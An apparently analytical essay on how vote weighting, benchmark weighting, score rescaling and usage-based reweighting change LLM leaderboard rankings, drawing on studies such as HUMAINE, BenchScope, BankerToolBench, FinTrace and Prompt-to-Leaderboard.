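Arena does not select its voters. For *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) recruited voters through Prolific, which supplies research participants. Their study, HUMAINE, had 23,404 participants in the US and UK, spread across 22 groups defined by country and by age, ethnicity or politics. Each participant chose a topic, sent the same messages to two of 28 models for at least three turns, and then picked a winner.

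HUMAINE's participants brought different prompts from Arena's users. In HUMAINE, 71.5% of the conversations were requests for information, and health was the most common subject. Technical assistance made up 2.4%, compared with 30% for software and AI in Arena, though the two studies define their categories differently.

Petrova and colleagues compared each model's rank within a group with its overall rank. The average difference was 2.8 places for age groups, 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age. Among people aged 55 and over, it came fifth in the US and tenth in the UK. Participants chose their own topics, so some of the differences between age groups may reflect what they asked about rather than what kind of answer they preferred.

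Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first overall, with a 95.6% probability of leading the ranking for the population as a whole, but it didn't rank first among young Americans.

### Weighting the votes to a census

HUMAINE's overall ranking uses post-stratification, a method from survey research. The researcher estimates a result for each group in the sample, then averages the results, weighting each group by its share of the population. If older people make up 20% of a sample but 40% of the population, their result gets 40% of the weight.

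In HUMAINE this takes four steps. The first is a model of a single vote. Each language model has a baseline skill θ and an adjustment u for every age group, ethnic group and political group. For a given voter, the advantage of model i over model j is

η = (θᵢ − θⱼ) + (1/√3) × (Uᵢ − Uⱼ)

where Uᵢ is the sum of model i's adjustments for the voter's age, ethnicity and politics. Dividing by √3 keeps the combined effect of the three traits on the same scale as one. The chances of a win for i, a tie and a win for j are proportional to e^η, ν and e^(−η), where ν measures how readily people declare ties.

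Next, Petrova and colleagues estimate all the skills and adjustments together. They use partial pooling, which pulls each adjustment towards zero unless the votes clearly support a larger one. This prevents a handful of lopsided votes from sending a score towards infinity, which can happen when each small group is ranked separately. The adjustments for each trait average to zero across its groups, so θ is the skill for an equal mix of groups.

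The third step applies the census. For each model,

population skill = θ + (1/√3) × (Σw·u for age + Σw·u for ethnicity + Σw·u for politics)

where w is a group's share of the population. Suppose, with invented numbers, that only age matters:

| Age group | Share of population | Adjustment for Model A | Adjustment for Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 28% | +0.30 | 0 |
| 35–54 | 32% | 0 | 0 |
| 55 and over | 40% | −0.30 | 0 |

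If A's baseline skill is 0.10 and B's is 0.09, A leads when the three groups count equally. With the population shares, A's weighted adjustment is 0.28 × 0.30 − 0.40 × 0.30, or −0.036. Dividing by √3 gives −0.021, which lowers A's skill to 0.079 and puts B ahead.

Finally, Petrova and colleagues turn the population skills into a leaderboard. They compare each model with each of the 27 others, and its score for each comparison is its chance of winning plus half its chance of a tie. They repeat the calculation for many plausible sets of skills and adjustments, and Gemini 2.5 Pro comes first in 95.6% of them.

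Population skill is a weighted sum, so the earlier rules for reversals also apply to it. Calculating it requires only the population's share of each age group, ethnic group and political group, not the share of combinations such as young Black Conservatives. This assumes that the effects of the three traits are additive.

Petrova and colleagues checked this assumption using tie rates. In the US, combinations of age and politics explained only 7% of the variation between groups beyond what each explained separately. For politics and ethnicity in the UK, the figure was 50%, though some of those combinations had very few votes, one only 26. Tie rates are also only an indirect measure of which model people prefer.

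Post-stratification can correct only for traits that the researcher has recorded. HUMAINE's weights don't account for education, gender or income, or for how people who take paid online studies differ from everyone else. Preference datasets rarely include their raters' demographics, according to *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), so most can't be corrected even this far.

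A census is one possible target for weighting, but a company with mostly young customers should give young voters more weight than their share of the census population.

### Single slices as the extreme case

Nearly all the rank changes in these studies come from giving one slice all the weight. Minimax-m1 rises from 19th to first for someone who asks only mathematical questions, and Magistral ranks first for a product used only by young Americans. Jung and colleagues built an interactive tool for blending topics, but don't report how the ranking changes under any particular blend. HUMAINE uses a realistic blend, but Petrova and colleagues don't publish the ranking with equal group weights for comparison, so the effect of the census weights is unknown.

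Blends usually change a ranking much less than single slices do. If a topic's win rates have a correlation of r with the overall win rates, and both are equally spread out, then an even blend of the two has a correlation of √((1 + r)/2) with the overall win rates. For r = 0.60, the lowest figure among the Arena topics, this gives 0.89. (The formula is for ordinary correlation, but rank correlations usually behave similarly.)

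A model may need a very large change of weights to reach first place. In mathematics, minimax-m1 won 82% of its decisive votes. Suppose it wins 55% on other topics, and the overall leader wins 70% on every topic. Minimax-m1 would then lead only if mathematics made up more than 56% of the weight. Mathematics makes up about 6% of prompts by Arena's labels, so a user with five times the usual share of mathematics prompts would still prefer the overall leader.

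Because a blended score is a weighted average, the gap between two models on a blend lies between their smallest and largest slice gaps. A model's rank on the blend, however, can be higher or lower than its rank on every slice. Suppose Model A wins 80% of its votes on coding and 40% on writing, Model B wins 40% and 80%, and Model C wins 65% on both. C is second in each slice but first on an even blend, with 65% against 60% for the others. Someone who considered only the winner of each slice would miss C.

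## Changing the weights of benchmarks in a combined index

A combined index averages a model's results on several benchmarks into a single score. As with blends of topics, the model with the best average may not be the best on any single benchmark. *BenchScope* describes an index of six benchmarks in which the top model of 4,576 ranked 441st in mathematics.

Most indices list each benchmark's weight, but the ranking also depends on how many items each benchmark has, how the index rescales scores, and whether it averages scores or ranks.

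### Equal weight per item or per benchmark

Suppose an index combines a mathematics contest of 30 questions with a knowledge test of 12,000. Pooling the questions and weighting them equally gives the contest 0.25% of the weight, so the index is nearly identical to the knowledge test score. Averaging the two benchmark scores gives the contest 50%. Each contest question then counts as much as 400 knowledge questions, and one more right answer in the contest raises the index by 1.7 points.

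Weighting the benchmarks equally instead of pooling their questions also makes the index noisier. For a model that gets 60% on both benchmarks, the standard error rises from about 0.45 to about 4.5 percentage points, and the effective sample size falls from 12,030 questions to about 120.

Neither method is neutral. Pooling weights each benchmark by its number of questions, and a benchmark may have many questions only because they were easy to write. Equal weighting makes the result depend on how the questions are divided into benchmarks. If the index's makers split the knowledge test into separate science and humanities tests, knowledge would go from half of the weight to two thirds.

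The scores in *BankerToolBench* show the effect on real models. Its 100 investment banking tasks fall into five groups: 37 on financial modelling, 30 on valuation, 27 on client materials, 3 on market analysis and 3 on other work. The table gives the published scores of the top five models, then new calculations based on the published group scores. In the last column, client materials have half of the weight and the other groups share the rest in their original proportions.

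| Model | Every task equal | Five groups equal | Client materials at half |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 58.1 | 57.4 | 58.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 56.1 | 54.8 | 56.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53.6 | 51.0 | 52.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.2 | 54.7 | 55.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 52.3 | 54.1 | 53.8 |

GPT-5.4 stays first, but Gemini 3.1 Pro falls from third to fifth under both new weightings. When the groups count equally, each market analysis task has about 12 times the weight of a financial modelling task. Gemini scores 35 on market analysis and Claude Opus 4.6 scores 47, so the three market analysis tasks cause much of the change. Equal group weights also reduce the effective sample size from 100 tasks to 33, so this result is weak evidence for preferring Claude. The column that gives client materials half the weight is more convincing, because that group has 27 tasks.

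### Putting benchmarks on a common scale

Benchmarks with the same nominal weight can affect a ranking to very different degrees. If models score between 20% and 80% on one benchmark and between 88% and 94% on another, the first benchmark will largely determine the order.

Some indices correct for this by dividing each benchmark's scores by their standard deviation across models. Suppose Model A scores 60 and 90 on two benchmarks, and Model B scores 55 and 94. A leads on the plain average by 75 to 74.5. If the standard deviations are 10 and 2, A is half a standard deviation ahead on the first benchmark and two standard deviations behind on the second. B therefore leads after rescaling.

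Rescaling here is the same as giving the second benchmark five times the weight of the first. That makes sense if the small differences in its scores reflect real differences in ability. If nearly all models score near the maximum and the remaining differences are mostly luck, rescaling magnifies the effect of luck on the index. The standard deviations also depend on which models are in the index, so adding a few weak models can change the benchmark weights used to rank the other models.

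Even a simple conversion of scores to a common scale involves a weighting decision. *FinTrace* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests 13 models on financial questions that require calls to external tools, and averages nine metrics. Three metrics run from 0 to 1, and a judge model marks the other six from 1 to 5. The paper divides these marks by 5, so the lowest possible mark becomes 0.2 and the judged metrics use only four fifths of the scale from 0 to 1.

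Subtracting 1 from each judged score and dividing by 4 would use the whole scale, but it would also raise each judged metric's weight by a quarter relative to the other three. With the published scores, this change lowers the leader, Claude Opus 4.6, from 0.788 to 0.740 and the last model, Qwen-3.5-9B, from 0.412 to 0.290. The order of the 13 models stays the same.

### Averaging scores or ranks

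An index can avoid the problem of scales by ignoring the size of score differences, so that a one-point win counts as much as a thirty-point win. Mean win rate does this by averaging, across benchmarks, the share of other models that a model beats.

The drawback of ranking by win rate is that the order of two models can depend on which other models are included. Suppose A beats B on two of three benchmarks, so A's win rate is 67% and B's is 33%. If C and D are added, and both score below A and B on the first two benchmarks but between B and A on the third, A's win rate stays at 67% because it beats every other model on two benchmarks and none on the third. B's rises to 78%, so B now ranks above A even though neither model's scores have changed.

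*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the makers of HELM, Stanford University's suite of language model tests, originally used mean win rate because their tests had different metrics. They switched to mean scores for HELM Capabilities in 2025, citing that win rates depend on which models are included and are sensitive to small score changes.

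Another option is pairwise majority, which compares two models at a time and ranks the one that does better on more benchmarks above the other. Other models can't affect that comparison, but the results can form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

### How many tasks it takes to reach first place

Gordienko and colleagues compare these rules by how easily a developer could cheat. They imagine a developer trains a model on the test data for some tasks, which gives it a perfect score on those tasks and changes nothing else. They then calculate the fewest tasks needed to put the model first. The study varies one model's scores, not the weights of the tasks.

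They used two suites. The first was 57 subjects from MMLU, a general knowledge test, with 22 models. The second was the 24 tasks of BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a reasoning benchmark, with 4,507 models. The table gives the number of tasks for the median model.

| Rule | MMLU, of 57 | BBH, of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) |
| Median score | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
| Pairwise majority | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) |
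| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

Under the mean, the best strategy is to pick the tasks with the most room for improvement. If a model averages 60% on 24 tasks and the leader averages 80%, the model needs 480 more points in total to tie. A perfect score on a typical task adds 40 points, so 12 tasks are enough.

Under pairwise majority, a model needs to match or beat each rival on half of the tasks, so perfect scores on half are always enough. The median has a similar limit because it depends only on the middle of a model's scores.

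Under mean win rate, a model must cheat on many more tasks to reach first place in a large field. Suppose the leader beats 97% of models on an average task and the cheating model beats 50%. A perfect score on one task can raise the cheating model's win rate on that task by only 50 points, so the model needs perfect scores on nearly all the tasks to make up the 47-point difference.

Gordienko and colleagues conclude that mean win rate is the hardest rule to manipulate. This is true for a typical model, which is far from first place, but they acknowledge that the risk is greater for strong models. On BBH, 0.98% of models could reach the top with five tasks or fewer under the mean, compared with 0.49% under mean win rate and 0.33% under pairwise majority. The confidence intervals for the last two figures overlap, so mean win rate has no clear advantage over pairwise majority among the models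 most likely to benefit from cheating.

A rule that resists cheating can still give a ranking that depends heavily on the weights. Mean win rate may even make a ranking more sensitive to the weights, because two models with nearly equal scores on a benchmark can have very different win rates if many other models score between them.

### Random weights on six benchmarks

*BenchScope* tests the benchmark weights in the Open LLM Leaderboard v2, which the model-sharing platform Hugging Face launched in 2024. The leaderboard averages scores on six benchmarks: BBH, MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), MATH, GPQA (graduate-level science), MuSR (reasoning about long stories) and IFEval (following precise instructions).

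The study drew 10,000 sets of Dirichlet weights for the six benchmarks and recorded how often the model that ranked first under equal weighting lost first place. The two middle columns of the table are calculated from the formula for the variance of Dirichlet weights. The effective number of benchmarks is calculated in the same way as the effective sample size, with benchmarks in place of items.

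| Concentration α | Standard deviation of each weight (mean 16.7%) | Effective number of benchmarks, of 6 | Draws with a different leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.8 points | 5.5 | 12% |
| 5 | 6.7 points | 5.2 | 19% |
| 1 | 14.1 points | 3.5 | 38% |
| 0.1 | 29.5 points | 1.5 | 63% |

At α = 10, most weights stay between about 12% and 22%. Few people could justify giving mathematics a weight of 17% rather than 20%, yet changes of roughly this size replace the leader in one draw out of eight.

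*BenchScope* concludes that first place reflects a choice of weights more than anything the six benchmarks reliably measure. That is fair, but only 23 of the 4,576 models ever came first in the draws at α = 1, so someone with no idea how to weight the benchmarks could still narrow the choice to about two dozen models.

### Counting the same ability twice

BBH and MMLU-Pro, the closely matched pair mentioned earlier, have a Spearman correlation of 0.96. If they measure the same ability, that ability gets a third of the weight in the index, while mathematics gets a sixth.

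To measure this overlap across all six benchmarks, *BenchScope* uses effective dimensionality. It splits the variation in the models' scores into uncorrelated directions, known as principal components, and computes

ED = 1 / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ₆²)

where each λ is the share of the variation along one direction. This is the formula for effective sample size with shares of variation in place of weights. Six unrelated benchmarks with equal variation would give 6, and six that always rose and fell together would give 1. The leaderboard's value is 1.7, and a single direction accounts for 76% of the variation. Removing MMLU-Pro changes the value by less than 0.02, while removing IFEval changes it by 0.30.

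Removing MMLU-Pro displaced the leader and moved 1,477 models by more than 100 places, even though the benchmark adds almost nothing by this measure and *BenchScope* advises that one of two benchmarks this similar can be retired without losing information. Kendall's tau between the old and new rankings was still 0.946, and nine of the top ten models stayed in the top ten.

Part of the explanation is that removing MMLU-Pro raises the weights of the other benchmarks. BBH and MMLU-Pro together had 33% of the weight before the removal, and BBH alone has 20% afterwards. The combined weight of the other four rises from 67% to 80%. Even if MMLU-Pro were an exact copy of BBH, removing it would therefore favour models that are better at mathematics or at following instructions. The index could count the pair once without discarding the MMLU-Pro results by giving BBH and MMLU-Pro 10% each and the other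 four benchmarks 20% each.

The two benchmarks are also less alike than one might expect from a correlation of 0.96. In a list of 4,576 models, that correlation is compatible with a root-mean-square difference of about 370 places between a model's ranks on the two benchmarks. Among models with at least 30 billion parameters, the correlation is 0.88.

Double counting is not always a mistake, since someone who mainly needs the ability that BBH and MMLU-Pro share may want it to have a third of the weight or more. The overlap is a problem when the makers of an index believe they have given six different abilities equal weight.

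### Choosing benchmarks and choosing weights

*BenchScope* also finds that the choice of benchmarks affects the ranking more than the choice of weights. It ranked the models on every set of four benchmarks and compared each ranking with that of the full index. Tau ranged from 0.764 for the worst set to 0.943 for the best. A set of three benchmarks chosen to overlap as little as possible (IFEval, MATH and MuSR) gave a tau of 0.837, and only five of the original top ten models stayed in the top ten.

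The evidence for this finding is weaker than it looks because the two experiments partly test the same thing. Leaving out a benchmark sets its weight to zero, and equal weights on four of the six benchmarks give an effective number of 4 benchmarks, which is typical of Dirichlet draws at α = 1.5. *BenchScope* also reports different measures for the two experiments, giving rank correlations for the sets of benchmarks but changes of leader for the random weights.

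The four benchmarks that best reproduce the full index are IFEval, MATH, BBH and MMLU-Pro. They include both near-duplicates, presumably because the full index gives so much weight to the ability those two measure. Agreement with the full index therefore can't show that a set of benchmarks is well chosen.

In another sense, the choice of benchmarks does matter more than their weights. None of these six tests how well a model writes in Thai or handles a refund request, so no weighting of them can measure those abilities.

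### Leaderboards that barely move

Several other benchmark papers from 2026 report rankings that hardly change when the weights do. *BankerToolBench* grades each task against a list of about 150 criteria, with weights from 1 for "nice to have" to 10 for "critical". It tripled the weight of each category of criteria and also tried three other scales, including one that weights all criteria equally and one that runs from 1 to 100.

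Cao and colleagues left out each of FinTrace's nine metrics in turn, gave groups of metrics equal weight, and replaced the mean with the median. In *DashArena*, Wang and Deng (2026) had models build interactive data dashboards and a judge model compare them in pairs. They reweighted the tasks and topics and tried three ways of turning the comparisons into a ranking.

*Automated Logging Is Language-Sensitive* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models add logging statements (lines that record what a program is doing) to code in six programming languages. It ranked the models separately in each language, which is the same as giving that language all the weight.

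| Source | Models | Weightings tried | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| *BankerToolBench* | 9 | Three other scales for criteria; six categories of criteria tripled in turn | Tau of at least 0.944 |
| Cao and colleagues | 13 | Nine metrics dropped in turn; two groupings with equal weight; median | Tau of at least 0.974 |
| Wang and Deng | 7, plus human-made dashboards | Equal tasks; equal topics; 14 topics dropped in turn | Tau of at least 0.857 when a topic is dropped |
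| Zhong and colleagues | 7 | Each of six languages alone | Average rho of 0.912 between languages |

Swapping two neighbouring models lowers tau from 1 to 0.944 in a ranking of nine models (36 pairs) and to 0.974 in a ranking of thirteen (78 pairs). The lowest correlations for *BankerToolBench* and FinTrace therefore each reflect one such swap.

A long list can have far more changes in order than a short one at a similar tau. *BenchScope* reports a tau of 0.946 after removing MMLU-Pro, which is almost the same as the lowest figure for *BankerToolBench* but corresponds to about 280,000 reversed pairs and a new leader.

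In DashArena, giving each task equal weight did not change the ranking, and giving each topic equal weight swapped only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash, whose confidence intervals overlap. Dropping a topic moved no model by more than two places. Some of that movement is probably noise, since leaving out 20 of the 120 tasks at random lowered tau to 0.945 on average.

The logging result is stronger than its correlation suggests, because Gemini 3.1 Pro came first and Claude Sonnet 4.6 second in all six languages. Gemini would therefore lead on any mix of the languages. This held for code from finished projects, but not for a smaller set of 744 real changes in which developers had added logging statements. That set has 426 cases in Python and only 23 in C++, so noise may explain some of the difference.

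### Why one index is fragile and the others are steady

The Open LLM Leaderboard has far more models close to the top than the shorter leaderboards do. Many of its 4,576 entries are modified versions of the same few models, so a small change of weights could put many different models ahead of the leader. The shorter leaderboards have few pairs of models with close scores, and those are the pairs that swap places. In BankerToolBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 are 0.4 points apart. In FinTrace, the two models that swap when groups of metrics get equal weight score 0.589 and 0.585.

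The components also agree more in some indices than in others. In FinTrace, Claude Opus 4.6 does at least as well as second-placed Claude Sonnet 4.6 on all nine metrics, so no weighting can put Sonnet ahead. The benchmarks on the Open LLM Leaderboard agree less, with a correlation of 0.32 between IFEval and MuSR.

Benchmarks agree even less among the strongest models. When *BenchScope* computed effective dimensionality for groups of 500 models with similar overall scores, it was about 1.4 for fairly strong models and 2.5 for the strongest. In a separate set of 188 mostly well-known models, scores on MATH and MuSR had a correlation of −0.64, although the correlation was positive across the whole leaderboard. When models that do well on one benchmark tend to do badly on the other, the weight given to each matters a great deal.

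The range of weights tested is harder to compare, but it doesn't explain the whole contrast between FinTrace and the Open LLM Leaderboard. Dropping one of FinTrace's nine metrics leaves an effective number of 8, or 89% of the original. For the Open LLM Leaderboard's six benchmarks, Dirichlet draws at α = 10 typically leave an effective number that is 92% of the original. FinTrace's weights changed slightly more by this measure, yet Claude Opus 4.6 kept first place in every test, while the Open LLM Leaderboard's leader lost it in 12% of draws.

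However, the leaderboards that stayed stable were tested with fairly mild reweighting. *BankerToolBench* changed the weights of the grading criteria within each task but not the weights of different kinds of task. When its five groups of tasks count equally, two pairs of models change order and tau drops to 0.89, lower than in any of the paper's own tests.

Claude Opus 4.6's lead in FinTrace is also less secure than the tests suggest. It beats GPT-5.4 on seven of the nine metrics, but GPT-5.4 scores higher on whether the final answer is factually correct, with 3.00 to Claude's 2.65 out of 5. That metric has 11% of the weight. A calculation from the published scores puts GPT-5.4 ahead if the metric has more than 48% and the others share the rest equally. Cao and colleagues didn't test a weight nearly that high, but someone who needs correct answers and doesn't care how the model finds them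 might choose an even higher one.

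## Choosing weights that match a particular use

An evaluator who cares about only one thing, such as correct final answers, can give it most of the weight. Choosing weights is harder for a product with many users, since few operators know offhand what share of their requests involve coding or writing. The best source for those shares is a record of what users ask.

### From a log of requests to item weights

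To apply post-stratification to requests instead of voters, the operator draws a random sample of requests and sorts them into slices, then sorts the benchmark's items into the same slices by the same rules. Each item starts with an equal weight, which the operator multiplies by its slice's share of the requests divided by that slice's share of the items. The operator then recomputes every model's score with the new weights.

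In the benchmark of 1,000 mathematics, coding and writing items, equal weighting gives each item 0.1% of the total. Suppose 60% of logged requests are for writing help, 20% for mathematics and 20% for coding.

| Slice | Share of items | Share of requests | Factor | New weight of one item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 50% | 20% | 0.4 | 0.04% |
| Coding | 30% | 20% | 0.67 | 0.067% |
| Writing | 20% | 60% | 3 | 0.3% |

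As before, these weights put Model B ahead by 66 to 58, but they also make the scores less precise. The effective sample size falls from 1,000 to about 497, and the standard error of Model A's score rises from 1.4 points to 2.2. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the 200 writing items. Adding 200 more writing items would cut the standard error to 1.6 points, while adding 200 mathematics items would leave it at 2.2.

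The log sample can be fairly small. If the operator sorts only 200 requests, uncertainty in the estimated shares adds a standard error of about 0.7 points to B's 8-point lead. The timing of the sample matters more than its size. Anthropic (2026) reports in the June edition of its Economic Index that personal use makes up about 35% of conversations with its model Claude on weekdays and just under 50% on weekends. Questions about tax were eight times as common on April 14, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. A sample from one weekend, or from one week in April, would give the wrong weights for the rest of the year.

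Grading the models on a random sample of real requests is still more direct. About 500 graded requests would measure A's score as precisely as the reweighted benchmark does, and the result wouldn't depend on the choice of slices. Reweighting makes sense when sorting requests is much cheaper than grading answers, or when a company can't send its customers' messages to a dozen outside models.

### Weighting prompts without slices

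Slices treat all the items in them alike, so a request for a wedding speech counts the same as a request for a legal letter. An evaluator can instead give each item its own factor:

factor for prompt x = p(x) / q(x)

Here p(x) measures how common prompts like x are in the target distribution, and q(x) measures how common they are in the benchmark. Statisticians call this importance weighting. The slice method is the special case where all prompts in a slice have the same factor.

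Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Importance Sampling is All You Need*, apply this idea to coding benchmarks. New coding problems need tests to check whether solutions work, and writing those tests takes a lot of work. Their method, BIS, uses a model's results on an old benchmark to predict its average score on a new set of prompts, without requiring tests for the new prompts.

BIS first uses a small language model, BERT, to turn every prompt into a list of 768 numbers. It then trains two neural networks called importance weighted autoencoders, one on the old prompts and one on the new, to estimate how likely a given prompt is to appear in each set. For each old prompt, BIS divides the new-set likelihood by the old-set likelihood. It lowers any ratio above the 90th percentile to that level, rescales the ratios to sum to 1, and uses them as weights to average the model's scores on the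 old prompts.

Shi and colleagues tested BIS on four CodeLlama models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. They used the 1,140 problems of BigCodeBench to predict scores on 992 problems from HumanEval and its variants, and did the reverse. The average error was 1.1 points for CodeBLEU, which measures how closely a model's code resembles a reference solution. Most users care more about the share of problems solved. Shi and colleagues tested predictions of that share only for the smallest model, and the error was about 2 points.

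These errors are small, but the two benchmarks may have been easy to predict from each other. Linear regression, one of the simpler methods in the comparison, had errors of 0.5 to 3.4 points. For each model, the error had the same size but the opposite sign when the two benchmarks swapped roles. An unweighted average of the old scores would produce this pattern. If the regression did no more than take that average, the average error without any reweighting would have been about 1.7 points, and BIS reduced it by only about a third. With 100 prompts in each set, BIS's average error was about 10 points.

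The cap on large factors can also undo the reweighting. Suppose writing makes up 5% of a benchmark and 60% of use. Matching that use requires a factor of 12 for the writing items and 0.42 for all the others. The cap is set at the 90th percentile of these factors, which is 0.42, so every item ends up with the same weight. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that capping can introduce bias. They also treat extreme factors as a warning that the old benchmark has too few prompts like the new ones, which seems more useful than capping them.

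The experiments also don't show whether BIS ranks models correctly. An error that affects all models equally wouldn't change their order, but errors of a point or two in different directions could swap two models with close scores.

### A ranking for each prompt

On Arena, only 0.6% of prompts involve the database query language SQL. In *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025) estimate that a stable SQL ranking would need 3,000 to 5,000 votes on such prompts, and therefore about a million votes in total. They instead train a language model to predict the ranking for any prompt.

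The model takes a prompt and gives each of 130 language models a Bradley–Terry score for that prompt. Training adjusts these scores to fit up to 1.5 million Arena votes. Its input never includes the language models' answers, so it learns from the votes which language models tend to do well on which kinds of prompt. For example, it gives OpenAI's o1-mini a 69% chance of beating a version of GPT-4o on arithmetic and a 47% chance on a suspenseful horror story.

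To rank models for a company, Frick and colleagues run their predictor on a set of the company's prompts. For each pair of models, they average the predicted chance that one beats the other across all the prompts, then fit a single Bradley–Terry ranking to these averages. The prompts don't need to be sorted into slices, because each one contributes its own prediction and common kinds of prompt count more by appearing more often.

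Averaging the scores themselves would be simpler but could rank the models in the wrong order. Suppose Model A has a 99% chance of beating Model B on one prompt in five and a 35% chance on the rest. A wins only 48% of the time overall, yet its average score is higher because its large advantage on one prompt outweighs its smaller disadvantages on the other four.

Frick and colleagues tested this on Chinese prompts and mathematical prompts from Arena. With 100 to 250 prompts, the predicted ranking matched the ranking from held-out votes about as well as a ranking fitted directly to that category's training votes did. They also built routers that send each prompt to the model with the highest predicted score. In January 2025 the best of four routers scored 1389 on Arena, 25 points above the strongest single model available to it, which corresponds to winning about 54% of the time. All four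 routers beat the strongest single model, so the predictions contain useful information about individual prompts.

The evidence outside Arena is weaker. On LiveBench, a benchmark of 1,000 questions with checkable answers, the largest router scored 59.3% and the best single model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 59.2%. The smaller routers scored between 54.9% and 58.4%. This isn't evidence that prompt-level predictions improve on a good overall ranking, although tying with the best model is a respectable result for a router that had to predict from the prompts which models to use.

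A company can use the method to adjust for which prompts it receives, but the predictor still predicts which answer an Arena visitor would prefer. The predictor also can't rank a new model until people have voted on that model's answers. Frick and colleagues didn't test its predictions on a company's prompts against the preferences of that company's customers.

### Weights learned from a known ranking

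An evaluator can start from the ranking that the benchmark should produce, rather than from the prompts. Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) call this benchmark alignment in *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences*. Given a set of models and a target ranking, their method looks for item weights that put the models in that order.

For every pair in which the target ranking puts model i above model j, the method adds a penalty:

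log(1 + e^−(sᵢ − sⱼ))

where sᵢ and sⱼ are the two models' weighted scores. The penalty is close to zero if i is far ahead, 0.69 if they tie, and large if j is far ahead. The method adjusts the weights to make the total penalty as small as possible.

Gutierrez and colleagues used the results of 4,364 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard on 21,065 questions from five of its six benchmarks. Because they didn't have human rankings of that many models, they used reward models, which predict how people would rate an answer, to score each model's responses to the sixth benchmark, IFEval. They learned the weights from smaller models and tested them on larger ones. The table gives the correlation (Spearman's rho) with the target ranking of the larger models. "Best single task" means the one of 52 tasks that best matched the target.

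| Larger models and target | No reweighting | Best single task | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 billion parameters and up, helpfulness (ArmoRM) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 70 billion and up, helpfulness (ArmoRM) | 0.15 | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| 70 billion and up, honesty (DPA) | 0.19 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| 70 billion and up, helpfulness (GPT2) | 0.04 | 0.31 | 0.33 |

The names in brackets are the reward models. For the first three targets, the learned weights carried over to larger models much better than equal weights did. For the last target, the learned weights were no better than picking one suitable task.

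The method needed about 5,000 randomly chosen questions to reach its best performance, or about 1,500 if another method first selected the most informative ones. It also needed around 1,000 models with known ranks. Some groups of 20 models worked about as well, but Gutierrez and colleagues found those groups by checking the results on the larger models. They tried and failed to identify good groups in advance from the models' families and generations.

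### Do learned weights describe a use?

These weights fit a ranking, but they should not be read as a description of what people ask, partly because the method allows negative weights. A question with a negative weight lowers a model's score when the model answers it correctly, and no mix of prompts can contain a negative share of any question.

Many sets of weights can also produce the same ranking. Suppose that, for a certain chemistry question and a certain law question, every model in the training group gets both right or both wrong. The method can determine the combined weight of the two questions, but not how to divide it between them. A chemistry company and a law firm could therefore end up with the same weights.

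The target is a reward model's ratings of how helpful or honest answers to IFEval's instructions are, while the weighted items are mostly questions about mathematics, science and reasoning. A question may get a large weight because models with a certain kind of training both answer it correctly and write more helpfully. The weights might then fail on a new family of models for which correct answers and helpful writing aren't correlated.

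Gutierrez and colleagues also warn that anyone with a reliable target ranking may not need the benchmark. Learned weights are most useful to someone who has a laborious ranking of old models and wants to predict the ranking of new ones without repeating that work. The evidence for this use is fairly encouraging, but the weights should be checked against a few new models that people have ranked.

### What people ask ChatGPT and Claude

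Someone launching a new product has neither a usage log nor a target ranking, and may want to take a target distribution from published usage data. OpenAI and Anthropic have released the largest studies. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to sort messages from about 1.1 million conversations by topic.

| Topic | July 2024 | A year later |
|---|---|---|
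| Practical guidance, including tutoring | 29% | 29% |
| Writing | 36% | 24% |
| Seeking information | 14% | 24% |
| Technical help | 12% | 5% |
| Multimedia, such as making images | 2% | 7% |

Over the whole year, computer programming made up 4.2% of messages and mathematical calculation 3%. Among work-related messages, writing made up about 40% and technical help just over 10%.

OpenAI now updates these figures regularly, and its *Signals individual data* runs to September 2026. Its *From asking to doing* (2026) puts multimedia at 7.8% of messages worldwide after the release of a new image generator in April 2026, and at more than 10% in Brazil and Colombia.

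Anthropic's June 2026 figures classify conversations by what Claude produced. Explanations account for 17%, documents and reports for 15%, and guidance for 11%. Code and other technical work make up about a sixth. The Decoder reports that coding was the top use in Anthropic's earlier data, at 35% in February 2026. The two coding figures come from different samples and classification methods, so they don't establish that coding's share fell.

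Programming is also far more common in Claude's data than in ChatGPT's. Chatterji and colleagues compare its 4.2% share in their ChatGPT data with 33% of work-related conversations in an earlier Claude study. They attribute the difference partly to the products having different users and partly to the Claude study counting only requests that might relate to a job.

All these studies leave out a good deal of usage. Chatterji and colleagues exclude business and education plans, users under 18, people who weren't logged in, and people who opted out of sharing their messages for training. The newer OpenAI data also excludes enterprise use and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so OpenAI warns that the data probably underrepresents business and technical uses. Anthropic's breakdown of outputs covers chat and Cowork, a product for longer office tasks, but not its coding agent, Claude Code. A software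 company that took its weights from OpenAI's data or Anthropic's breakdown would give coding far too little weight.

The categories may not match a benchmark's slices either. In OpenAI's scheme, a student's request for help with algebra could count as tutoring, which accounts for 10.2% of messages, instead of mathematical calculation. Someone who uses these figures to give a mathematics benchmark a weight of 3% could be leaving out a lot of mathematics. Chatterji and colleagues released their labels for 100,000 public conversations from the WildChat dataset, so an evaluator can check what each category contains.

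### Uses that no item covers

Reweighting can't help where a benchmark has no items. If a slice's share of the benchmark is zero, its factor doesn't exist.

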